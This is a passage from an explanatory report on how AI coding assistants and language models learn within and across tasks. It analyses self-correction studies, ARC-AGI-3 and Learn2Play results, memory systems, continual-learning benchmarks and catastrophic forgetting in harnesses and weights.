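That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

However, the number of bytes is a weak measure of how much there is to learn. By this measure, a child staring at a wall for two seconds takes in as much as several novels contain. Children born blind receive far fewer bytes but still learn to speak and find their way around, although they do have touch, hearing and movement.

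In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun argues that a person can use a mental model to plan for a situation they have never faced, but a pure language model cannot plan this way. Developers therefore have to train it for every situation it may encounter, he says, and there will always be questions they didn't cover. He accepts that systems which generate several answers and select the best one do a form of search, but he no longer counts them as pure language models. Today's coding assistants aren't pure language models in this sense either, since they can run a test and change their approach.

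The main reply to LeCun is that models have learned far more from text than his argument suggests. He says he was surprised by how well such simple prediction works for text, and that learning from video has turned out to be much harder. People have already done much of the abstracting when they write. For example, someone reporting a bug mentions that 3 April came out as 4 March, but not how bright their screen was.

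Text describes some jobs more completely than others. Instructions for tying a shoelace omit most of what the fingers do, and robots have needed video and recorded movements to learn the rest. A coding assistant works largely with files, commands and error messages, which text describes almost completely. LeCun's objection therefore applies less to programming than to housework.

### How many words a child needs

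Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

BabyLM, a yearly research competition, tests how much a model can learn from roughly as much language as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, including transcribed speech and children's books. In the first round, in 2023, the best entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover grammar and basic language understanding, so the result doesn't mean that 100 million words could produce a modern chatbot. It does suggest that large models need only a small part of their training text to learn grammar. Much of the rest may go towards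 facts and rare skills that no single child acquires.

The comparison also favours the models in some ways. They receive text already divided into words, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound. Successful entries often went over the same text many times, and the organisers later limited training to ten passes.

The 2024 competition had a category for models that learned from both text and images, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines. So far, the competition offers no evidence that images make up for having less text, as they might if seeing the world is what makes children learn so efficiently. But the models were small, and captioned still images are very different from what a child sees and hears when someone pours milk while talking about it.

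## Correcting errors and learning new rules during a task

To correct an error in the middle of a task, a coding assistant has to notice the error, find the cause and fix it. It has learned from the error only if it behaves differently afterwards.

During the date repair, failed tests revealed both the original bug and the assistant's wrong first repair, so it didn't have to notice either on its own. It found the causes and made the repairs itself, and its second diagnosis went deeper than its first. Its later behaviour also changed a little, because the failed swap was still in its context.

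The assistant completely missed one error, the old copy of the function in the reminder code. No test covered that copy, so all the tests passed anyway. To catch the error, the assistant would have had to think to check whether anything else in the program read dates.

### Checking an answer without a test

Reviewing one's own work can do harm as well as good. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils:

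```
accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)·f − a·s
```

If a model gets 80% of answers right and then, while reviewing them, changes one in ten of those to wrong ones, it loses 8 points. It then has to fix 40% of its original wrong answers to get back to 80%. With a reliable test, the model revises only the answers that failed, so it leaves the right answers alone and the review can't lower its score.

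*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that when models were asked to review their answers to reasoning questions without outside feedback, their accuracy often stayed the same or fell. Some earlier studies had found improvements, but they had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained models to correct their own answers better, using a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question twice, and reinforcement learning rewards the second answer, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse. Before this training, a second try at competition mathematics lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 52.6% to 41.4%. After it, a second try raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of this change came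 from the model spoiling fewer right answers. The share of problems where it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

A model can miss an error even when it knows enough to correct it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors in users' messages and in the models' own partial answers. Models often corrected an error in a user's message but missed the same error in their own answer, and the average rate of such misses across 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the misses by 89.3%. Tsui suspects that the problem comes from training on human demonstrations, because people seldom write down a mistake and then correct it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's tendency to recheck its reasoning suggests that reinforcement learning may help.

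Coding assistants also get stuck on errors that have been reported to them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the logs of SWE-agent, an early coding assistant whose harness rejected edits with syntax errors and reported the reason. When the assistant tried to edit a file, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time. After one failed edit, it eventually succeeded 57.2% of the time. Part of the drop must arise because hard edits are more likely to fail in the first place. SWE-agent was running GPT-4 Turbo, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to how current assistants perform.

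### Games without instructions

When an assistant repairs a date function, it relies on what it learned about Python and calendars in training. To test whether a model can learn something new during a task, researchers need rules that could not have appeared in its training data.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test whether AI systems can learn new rules during a task. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of available actions, such as moving in a direction, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), which uses these games in an experiment, the player isn't told what the objects represent, what the actions do or what completes a level. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add new ones.

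Because its weights are fixed, a model can learn such rules only from the text in its context, for example a record that a blue block moved when the model pressed a key. Researchers call this in-context learning. It involves the same four steps as fixing a bug, except that the error is a wrong assumption about the game. Nobody points out this error, but the model can find it by comparing what it predicted with what happened.

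The score rewards players who learn from few actions. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, completing a level in the same number of actions as the human baseline earns 100%, taking more actions earns less, and taking fewer can earn up to 115%. An unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. If a game had three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a player who finished only the first two could get at most 50%, however few actions they took.

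According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who finished each level. An average person would score well below 100%, because people who fail a level don't count towards its baseline. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

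The best model scored about 0.5% at the release in March. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different harness.

### What the harness remembers

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses preserve different information between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh at each move. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

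OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of cutting old text, condensed it through compaction, which Codex also uses. On the 25 public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI ran this test on its own product. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair.

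ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, on games it has not published, at six settings for how much the model reasons (scores in percent):

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
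|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many did at the launch, because Sol's score came from the standard harness. With both models in the standard harness, the improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

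Neither harness contains hints about the games, so the adapter result shows that Astra can work out nearly all the rules by acting. The standard result suggests that it still does considerably worse when it can keep only its own notes. The adapter seems closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember earlier moves without having to decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should also be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

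ARC Prize's *Results* lists newer scores of 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. The list doesn't name the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the new scores probably shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%. Many models are still far behind. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles that show their rules through worked examples, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at inferring rules from prepared examples evidently isn't enough for ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to produce the examples.

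### Turning a game into a program

ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep using more actions than people even after they could finish the games. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

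Astra's notes suggest how it learns new rules during a task. It recorded objects, positions and rules in its own shorthand, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program that solved mazes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened, which gave it a check similar to a repository's tests.

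Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness around this idea. It has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against everything seen so far and plan inside it. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% in the official harness with the same weights. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%. The team reported these scores itself and raised them somewhat by rerunning every game that scored below 80 and keeping the better result, but the increase is far too large for the reruns to be the main explanation. People also contributed a method here, the idea of having the model write a program and test it.

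The very low scores in spring may have reflected trouble with seeing as well as with learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), which presents another set of discovery games, tested text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games and did not find the efficiency advantage that people have over AI systems on the originals. The text versions imitated the games' logic only approximately, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

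ARC-AGI-3's games are also easy to learn in some respects. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize points out that this leaves out the open-endedness of the real world, and does not claim that Astra's score makes it a general AI. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which records people thinking aloud as they play these games, calls for new benchmarks that go against players' expectations and require them to accumulate evidence.

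### Learn2Play Bench

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 text games with hidden rules, some of them deliberately contrary to common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion, but hard work doesn't. The player gets a goal and a list of actions, and learns the rest from the results of its actions. Because the games are text, the player doesn't need vision.

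Each player plays the same game for several episodes, five in fifteen of the games and ten in the five harder ones. A model makes three separate runs through each game. Its weights never change and it carries nothing from one run to the next, but within a run it can use whatever its harness keeps from earlier episodes. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same.

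The team measures both how well a player does and how much it improves. In GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, one run by Claude Opus 5 scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points, out of a possible 791. Scaled so that 791 counts as 100, the four measures for this run are:

```
peak       83                               → 10.5
average    (46 + 81 + 83 + 83 + 83) / 5     →  9.5
gain       (83 + 83)/2 − (46 + 81)/2        →  2.5
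slope      7.6 points per episode           →  1.0
```

The gain compares scores from the last two episodes with those from the first two, or the last three with the first three in longer games. The slope is that of a straight line fitted to all the scores. The final figures are averages over the runs and then over the games, with the five harder games counting three times as much as the others.

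These are some of the results. OpenCode is an open-source harness for coding assistants that works with many models.

| Player | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
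| Best five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

The improvement seems to come from experience. Kimi K3's gain was 0.3 when the team made it forget each episode before the next, and 16.9 when each new episode began with the full record of the earlier ones. For Opus 5, the same change raised the gain from −5.1 to 11.4. Each model had the same weights in both conditions, so the record must account for most of the difference. This counts as learning under the definition used in this report, though it lasts only as long as the record does.

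As with ARC-AGI-3, scores depended on the harness. Opus 5 peaked at 81.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 74.5 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol peaked at 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex and 57.0 in OpenCode. Li and colleagues attribute this to companies training their models in their own harnesses and fitting the harnesses to the models, which is plausible, although they didn't test it.

### Who the best human was

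The top row of the table, which gives a human peak of 84.3, combines the records of up to 20 people. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the team picked the one with the highest peak in that game. A model's peak, in contrast, is the average of the peaks in its three runs. If a model's runs peaked at 40, 60 and 80, its score would be 60, whereas three students with those peaks would give a human score of 80.

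The best score in a group can be far above the average even when everyone has the same skill. Suppose 25 equally skilled people play a game, their peak scores average 43.6, and luck alone gives those scores a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest peak would be about 83 on average. This is only an illustration, because the real students surely differed in skill and Li and colleagues don't report the spread of their scores. But the roughly four-point gap between 84.3 and 80.1 can't show that people are better at these games than Opus 5.5.

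Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0, ahead of the 53.5 averaged by the people chosen for their peak scores, even though choosing them this way had raised the human average from 31.2. The model played well more consistently, which may partly reflect different goals. The students were paid extra for the highest scores, so once they had a decent result, it made sense to risk a new strategy. They also had to play without code, while the models could write programs.

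Only one combination of model and method in the study, GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode, had a lower peak than the average participant's 43.6. The participants were college students who played for about an hour and may not have tried their hardest, but the selected top players are an even less suitable measure of how people usually learn.

### Where the agents stopped exploring

The GemForge run that levelled off at 83 used a method called EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions between episodes. After the model tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag, EvoTest added an instruction never to fuse second- or third-tier gems. Some of the forbidden combinations would have worked, but the model no longer tried them. In another run, Opus 5 in OpenCode drew a similar conclusion by itself after one failed fusion, noting "never combine tier-3 gems". It treated its list of recipes as complete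 and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, about 54% of the maximum.

In both runs, the model misidentified the cause of the failure. It noticed the failure and changed its later behaviour, but one bad combination is weak evidence about all the others. The mistake was also hard to discover later, because a model that avoids a whole class of actions never sees the result that would prove it wrong. Li and colleagues suggest keeping the original record alongside each rule, so that the model can go back to the evidence. With Kimi K3, the plain record beat all the methods that condense experience. With Opus 5, EvoTest and another condensing method reached higher peaks than the plain record, so the advice may not suit every model.

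Sometimes a model didn't use the feedback at all. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts. In several episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, even though the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. Kimi K3 instead compared the accepted dishes, ruled out sourness and temperature, and then tested saltiness. Stronger models showed the same weakness when details of a game, such as the menu, changed between episodes. The slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23 for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 4.10 to 3.51 for Opus 5.

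Li and colleagues believe people explore more than Opus 5 does. They compared the three best students in each game with six setups of the model. Consecutive episodes had an average similarity of 0.54 for the students and 0.66 for the model, where 1 means the same actions in the same order. When a score had just dropped, the students' next attempt was their best so far in 33% of cases, while the model's was in 22%.

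The second comparison includes only 39 drops for the students, of which 13 led to a new best, so chance could easily explain the difference. The team had also chosen these students for their high peaks, and people with high peaks are more likely to have recovered from a setback. One of the six setups kept no memory between episodes, and none used Claude Code or OpenCode, in which Opus 5 did best. The evidence that people vary their actions more is stronger, but varying them only helps if it improves their results.

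In Model Auditor, it was people who stopped exploring. The player sends test inputs to an unknown machine and then has to predict its outputs. One of the two best students ran 40 tests in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none in the fifth. The other had stopped testing by the third episode. Opus 5 wrote a program in the fourth episode to search for the machine's formula, and in the fifth it also checked whether any other formula would fit the same results. It scored 100 in both episodes.

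## Keeping lessons in notes and memory

A coding assistant's weights don't change when it fixes a bug, so it can carry a lesson into the next session only as text or code stored outside the model. Researchers call it continual learning when an assistant improves this way over a sequence of tasks without losing abilities it already had.

### What a harness can keep

| What the harness keeps | In the date-parsing example | Main weakness |
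|---|---|---|
| The full record | Every command, test result and remark from the repair | It is long and includes the wrong first repair |
| Notes | "The customer's region setting decides whether the day or the month comes first" | The model has to guess what will matter later |
| Records to search | Many past sessions, from which software fetches the ones that look relevant | The search can fetch the wrong ones |
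| A skill | A script that tries every date function on a British and an American customer | It can stop working when the program changes |
| An instruction file | A line that a developer adds to AGENTS.md | Somebody has to keep it up to date |

AGENTS.md is a text file that holds a repository's instructions for coding assistants, such as how to run the tests. Harnesses that support it add its contents to the model's context.

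Searching past records requires some way to judge which ones are relevant. In the version of the memory system Mem0 that *SWE Context Bench* tested, a language model first extracts short facts from past sessions. Another model then turns each fact into a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new task arrives, the software converts its description too and compares the lists:

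```
similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)
```

Here q is the list for the new task and m is the list for a stored fact. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar the task and the fact should be in meaning. The highest-scoring facts go into the model's context.

### One lesson, from the first bug to the second

Suppose the assistant learned during the date repair that the region setting decides the order of day and month. It could lose this lesson at four points before it finishes fixing the reminder bug.

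The system writes the note before it has any sign of the reminder bug. "Fixed the month-first bug in the invoice parser" is true but doesn't help much. "Dates put the day first" is worse, because it's wrong for American customers. *SWE Context Bench* includes a real example of how notes about the same bug can differ, from the web framework Django. The memory system Mem0 recorded only that a certain setting could produce duplicate options in a form. LangMem, another memory system, also recorded the cause, a database operation that returned several rows for the same object.

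The note can go out of date. If a developer moves the region setting from the customer's record to the company's, the note still points to the old place.

A week later, the search may miss the note. The new bug report is about some customers getting payment reminders on the wrong day, and it doesn't mention invoices or the order of day and month. A note about the email schedule might seem more relevant.

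Finally, the assistant may ignore the note even when it is in its context, or follow it even though the code has changed. If the lesson had an 80% chance of getting through each of the four stages, it would get through all four only 41% of the time.

*Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026), a report from Dosu, which sells shared memory for coding assistants, illustrates the last stage. It's a vendor's account of its own sessions, so it can't show how common the problem is. The report covers 107 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex worked on a public code library. The library's tests may fail to load unless someone first builds the other packages they depend on. AGENTS.md lists this build step, and Codex loaded that file in every session. Even so, Dosu's analysis counted the build rule as something the assistants learned in 59 sessions, across 40 tasks. In one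 session, Codex worked it out only after its tests had failed with an import error, which AGENTS.md doesn't connect with the build step. Dosu's saved notes did connect failures with their fixes, but some contained wrong file paths.

### Measuring what experience adds

Giving the assistant the reminder bug with and without its notes would produce two scores. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, combine two such scores into a learning gain, a measure with precedents in education research:

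```
gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without)
```

In their coding task, a repair in one step scores 1, and every further step costs 1/40. Suppose the assistant needs 25 steps without experience, for a score of 0.40, and 19 steps with it, for a score of 0.55. The gain is:

```
(0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40)  =  0.15 / 0.60  =  25%
```

The assistant has made a quarter of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.80 to 0.95 is also 0.15, but it's a gain of 75%, because there was less room to improve. Subtracting the score without experience matters because a strong model can do well on every bug without learning anything from the earlier ones.

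### Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark, released in June 2026, has six tasks, each a long series of related problems. The system fixes bugs, queries a database, tracks which radio channels are in use, predicts how long patients with a fictional disease will survive, forecasts furniture sales and plays poker. The problems in each series share something the system has to discover, such as an opponent's betting habits. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

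The coding task consists of 19 real bugs, first nine from the Python library tablib and then ten from another, tenacity. Each bug comes in a fresh copy of the repository, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. An unsolved bug scores 0. A system that remembers where the main code is and how to run the tests should need fewer steps, until the switch to tenacity makes most of that knowledge useless. Asawa and colleagues intended the tasks' hidden patterns to be impossible for models to know from training, but the coding task probably meets this condition least well because both libraries are public.

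In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about product reviews, using as few exploratory queries as possible. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. After question 20, a new column holds updated electronics prices, but the old column is still there. A query that was right at question 10 can therefore return an outdated price at question 30 without any error message.

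The team compared several ways of keeping experience:

- Full context leaves the whole history in the model's context.
- With a notepad, the model updates its own notes at every step and sees them at the next.
- Mem0 extracts facts and retrieves the ten most relevant.
- ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after each problem.
- Claude Code and Codex each handle a task as one long conversation, which they condense as it grows.

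The researchers tested twelve combinations of these methods with five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet 4.6 with full context gained the most, 25.4%. It gained 23.9% in Claude Code and 18.2% with a notepad. ACE gained 8.6%, but it ran with GPT-5.4, so it should be compared with that model's 20.1% gain with full context. ACE cost the most, at about $63 for all six tasks, compared with $18 for GPT-5.4 with full context.

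Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, and for the notepad with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad gained 9.4% and full context only 6.2%, and Mem0's gain of 20.2% with GPT-5.4 was about the same as full context's. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The totals in their paper imply these gains, in percent:

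| Task | Sonnet 4.6, full context | Sonnet 4.6, notepad | GPT-5.4, full context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Querying a database | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Tracking radio channels | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Forecasting sales | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |
| Predicting survival | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Playing poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
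| Average | 25.4 | 18.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 8.6 |

Most of the notepad's disadvantage with Sonnet comes from poker, where the model did much worse with its notes than with no memory. Without poker, the averages would be about 30% for full context and 27% for the notepad.

The survival task shows a weakness of the gain measure. Sonnet's gain was larger with the notepad than with full context, but its final score was lower. The notepad score was below zero, meaning that Sonnet's predictions were worse than using the study's overall average for every group of patients. The gain was positive only because the notepad system did even worse without its earlier notes.

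The coding results are less certain than they look in the table. The researchers measured each system's score without experience only once. For the four GPT-5.4 systems that used full context, a notepad, Mem0 or ACE, these baselines ranged from 8.1 to 10.0 points out of 19, although the model and the bugs were the same. Differences between the systems may explain part of that range, but the range is as large as most of the gains from experience. Mem0 rose from 8.1 to 11.1 points, and ACE rose from 10.0 to 11.6, the highest score of all. In four of the twelve combinations, experience lowered the coding score.

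A gain of 25% may also understate the systems' ability. On the coding task, 100% would mean fixing every bug in a single step, which even the library's developers probably couldn't do.

### Why notes can do worse than the full record

A note usually leaves out the evidence for its conclusion, so the model can't check a mistaken rule in a later session, such as Opus 5's ban on combining certain gems. That may be why one of the models in Learn2Play Bench did better with the full record than with any condensed form. Rewriting a note repeatedly adds to the risk, because each new version can omit a detail that the previous one kept.

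Agents sometimes fail even when they have the information they need. In the sales task, an agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast about 230 a year for the next five years. When that seemed too low, it switched to growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It gave the latest result more weight than everything it had seen before. In the survival task, an agent had detailed notes from earlier studies. At the fifteenth study, it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimate. The agent did not apply the notes it had, so better notes would not have prevented this.

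*SWE Context Bench*, released in February 2026, seems to contradict the advice to keep full records. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first tried to fix 300 bugs, and the researchers saved each session, whether or not the fix worked. The model then tried to fix 99 more bugs that were linked to the earlier ones on GitHub.

| What the assistant received | Bugs solved | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | |
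| All the full records, to search for itself | 26.3% | 0% |
| The right full record | 27.3% | 1% |
| All the summaries, to choose from | 22.2% | −5% |
| The right summary | 34.3% | 11% |

The full records averaged about 25,600 tokens and included false starts, which the model could repeat. The summaries averaged 217 tokens. But when the assistant had to choose among the summaries itself, it found the right one for only 36% of the bugs and did worse than when it had no records or summaries.

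With 99 bugs, each percentage point is about one bug, so chance could explain the smaller differences. The benefit of the right summary is more convincing because it reappeared in a larger test with 376 bugs, where all five assistants' solve rates were 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points higher with the right summary. The assistants used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.3 Codex, Qwen3.5-plus, GLM-5 and MiniMax 2.7.

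That test was relatively easy, though. For at least 113 of the 376 bugs, the developers had originally fixed the bug and the earlier one in the same pull request, so a summary of the earlier repair could nearly give away the answer. The reminder bug would be harder because it needs a change in a different part of the program.

The two benchmarks' results are easier to reconcile if choosing what to keep is harder than shortening it. *SWE Context Bench* supplied the right summary because the researchers knew which bug came next, whereas the notepad in Continual Learning Bench had to be useful for whatever came next.

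The same difference may explain the conflicting results for Mem0. In *SWE Context Bench*, the assistant solved 24.2% of the bugs with Mem0 and Sonnet 4.5, slightly fewer than with no memory. Mem0 had to pick from 300 sessions across 12 repositories, and the facts it retrieved were only about 12 tokens long. In Continual Learning Bench, it had at most 18 earlier bugs to draw on, from two repositories. Two other retrieval systems, Supermemory (30.3%) and OpenViking (about 29%), did better than no memory in *SWE Context Bench*.

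### Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 120 tasks from 12 professional fields, with coding making up only a small part. Each task has five levels that build on one another. In one task, a team uses an old version of a processor design, and the agent first lists which later fixes affect the team's chips. At later levels it has to measure the effects of a bug, adapt the fixes to the old version, check its security and write a notice for customers. The agent's files remain available from level to level, and whatever its harness saves in memory carries over to the next task.

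The researchers tested 11 models in 17 combinations with four harnesses. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the levels with one submission each and 47.7% when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. Six of the models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, ran in two harnesses. With feedback, they averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. The harness matters here too, although it may have helped with using tools as well as with remembering.

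These scores do not measure learning on their own. No agent repeated the tasks with its memory reset, so nobody can calculate a learning gain, and the researchers themselves suggest that comparison as a separate experiment. The scoring also makes the later levels look harder than they may be. An agent that fails one level can't attempt the rest, and they all count as failures. An agent with a constant 80% chance of passing each level would therefore score:

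```
(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) / 5  ≈  54%
```

The grading also adds uncertainty. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and a submission must meet all of them. The AI grader agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were independent and equally common on correct work, a flawless submission would pass only about 42% of the time. Errors probably cluster on a few difficult requirements, so the true figure should be higher, but a grade for a whole level is still less reliable than a grade for a single requirement.

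### When a new lesson breaks an old one

A lesson enforced in the harness's code is much harder for a model to ignore than one written in a note. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (Zhao, Zhang and Li, 2026) studied two methods, AHE and Meta-Harness, that let a model rewrite the harness after looking at earlier attempts. It can change the instructions, the tools and the rules for accepting a submission. All the experiments used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, with fixed weights.

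The researchers first tuned the harness on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The share of bugs the assistant solved rose from 82% to 96% with AHE and to 94% with Meta-Harness. They then tuned each harness for five rounds on a different type of work and tested it on the bugs again:

| Bugs solved | AHE | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| After tuning on bugs | 96% | 94% |
| After further tuning on adding features | about 68% | 32% |
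| After further tuning on writing tests instead | 0% | about 2% |

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, a term that usually describes new training overwriting what a model's weights had stored. Here the cause was mostly a set of checks that suited only the newer work. An assistant writing a test should change only test files, so the harness began rejecting submissions that changed anything else. But a bug repair has to change the program itself, so the harness would reject any correct repair of the date function.

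Zhao and colleagues read the logs of tasks that the assistant had previously solved but now failed, and linked 87% of the failures to such checks. They then added individual changes to the best bug-fixing harness. The rule about test files alone cut its score from 96% to 0%. A workflow from the feature-writing tasks, which blocked package download commands among other things, cut it to 66%. New rules for managing time left the score at 96% but made the assistant take 79% longer.

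Continual Learning Bench found a milder problem when conditions changed within a task. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after a change separately from the gain on later ones. For ACE and for GPT-5.4 with full context, almost all the gain came on later problems, after the system had received feedback on the new conditions. Sonnet with a notepad was best at carrying something useful across a change, even though full context had a higher overall gain.

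The collapse to zero may overstate how hard forgetting is to avoid. The original instructions for the test-writing tasks all used the same wording. With that wording, Meta-Harness added a condition that required test files for those tasks and program changes for the others, which is roughly what a developer would want. But the condition identified the tasks by their fixed wording, so the researchers rephrased the instructions, and similar conditions no longer appeared. Rephrasing made sense because real requests don't follow a template. Still, developers usually make clear whether they want a test or a repair, so a better method might learn to tell the two apart.

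The scores after tuning are probably too high, because they seem to come from the same small samples of tasks used for tuning. This matters less for the evidence of forgetting, because one identifiable rule was enough to reduce the score to zero. Such a rule is also easy to undo, since a developer can read it and delete it, or go back to an earlier copy of the harness. A lesson stored in the weights is harder to remove because no single line contains it.

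## Changing the model after release

Training a released model further can store a lesson in its weights, so the model doesn't depend on a search to find it and the lesson takes up no room in the context. But the same weights hold everything else the model can do, so a change that fixes one behaviour can damage another.

### How new training damages old abilities

Imagine a model with only two weights, a and b, that decides how to read a date such as 03/04. An output of 1 means that the day comes first, and 0 means that the month does:

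```
output for an American customer = a
output for a British customer   = a + b
```

Both weights start at 0, so the model is right about American dates and wrong about British ones. A developer now trains it on British dates only. Raising either weight helps by the same amount, so training raises both equally and stops at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The British output is now 1, which is correct, but the American output has risen from 0 to 0.5.

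Any pair with a + b = 1 would have solved the British task. These pairs form a line on a graph, and training moved straight to the nearest point on it. Only one point on the line, a = 0 and b = 1, also keeps American dates right, but the British examples fit every point on the line equally well.

Replay, the oldest remedy, mixes old examples in with the new ones. When the training data includes some American dates, training returns a to 0 and raises b to 1. Replay requires the old data, which a company adapting someone else's model may not have.

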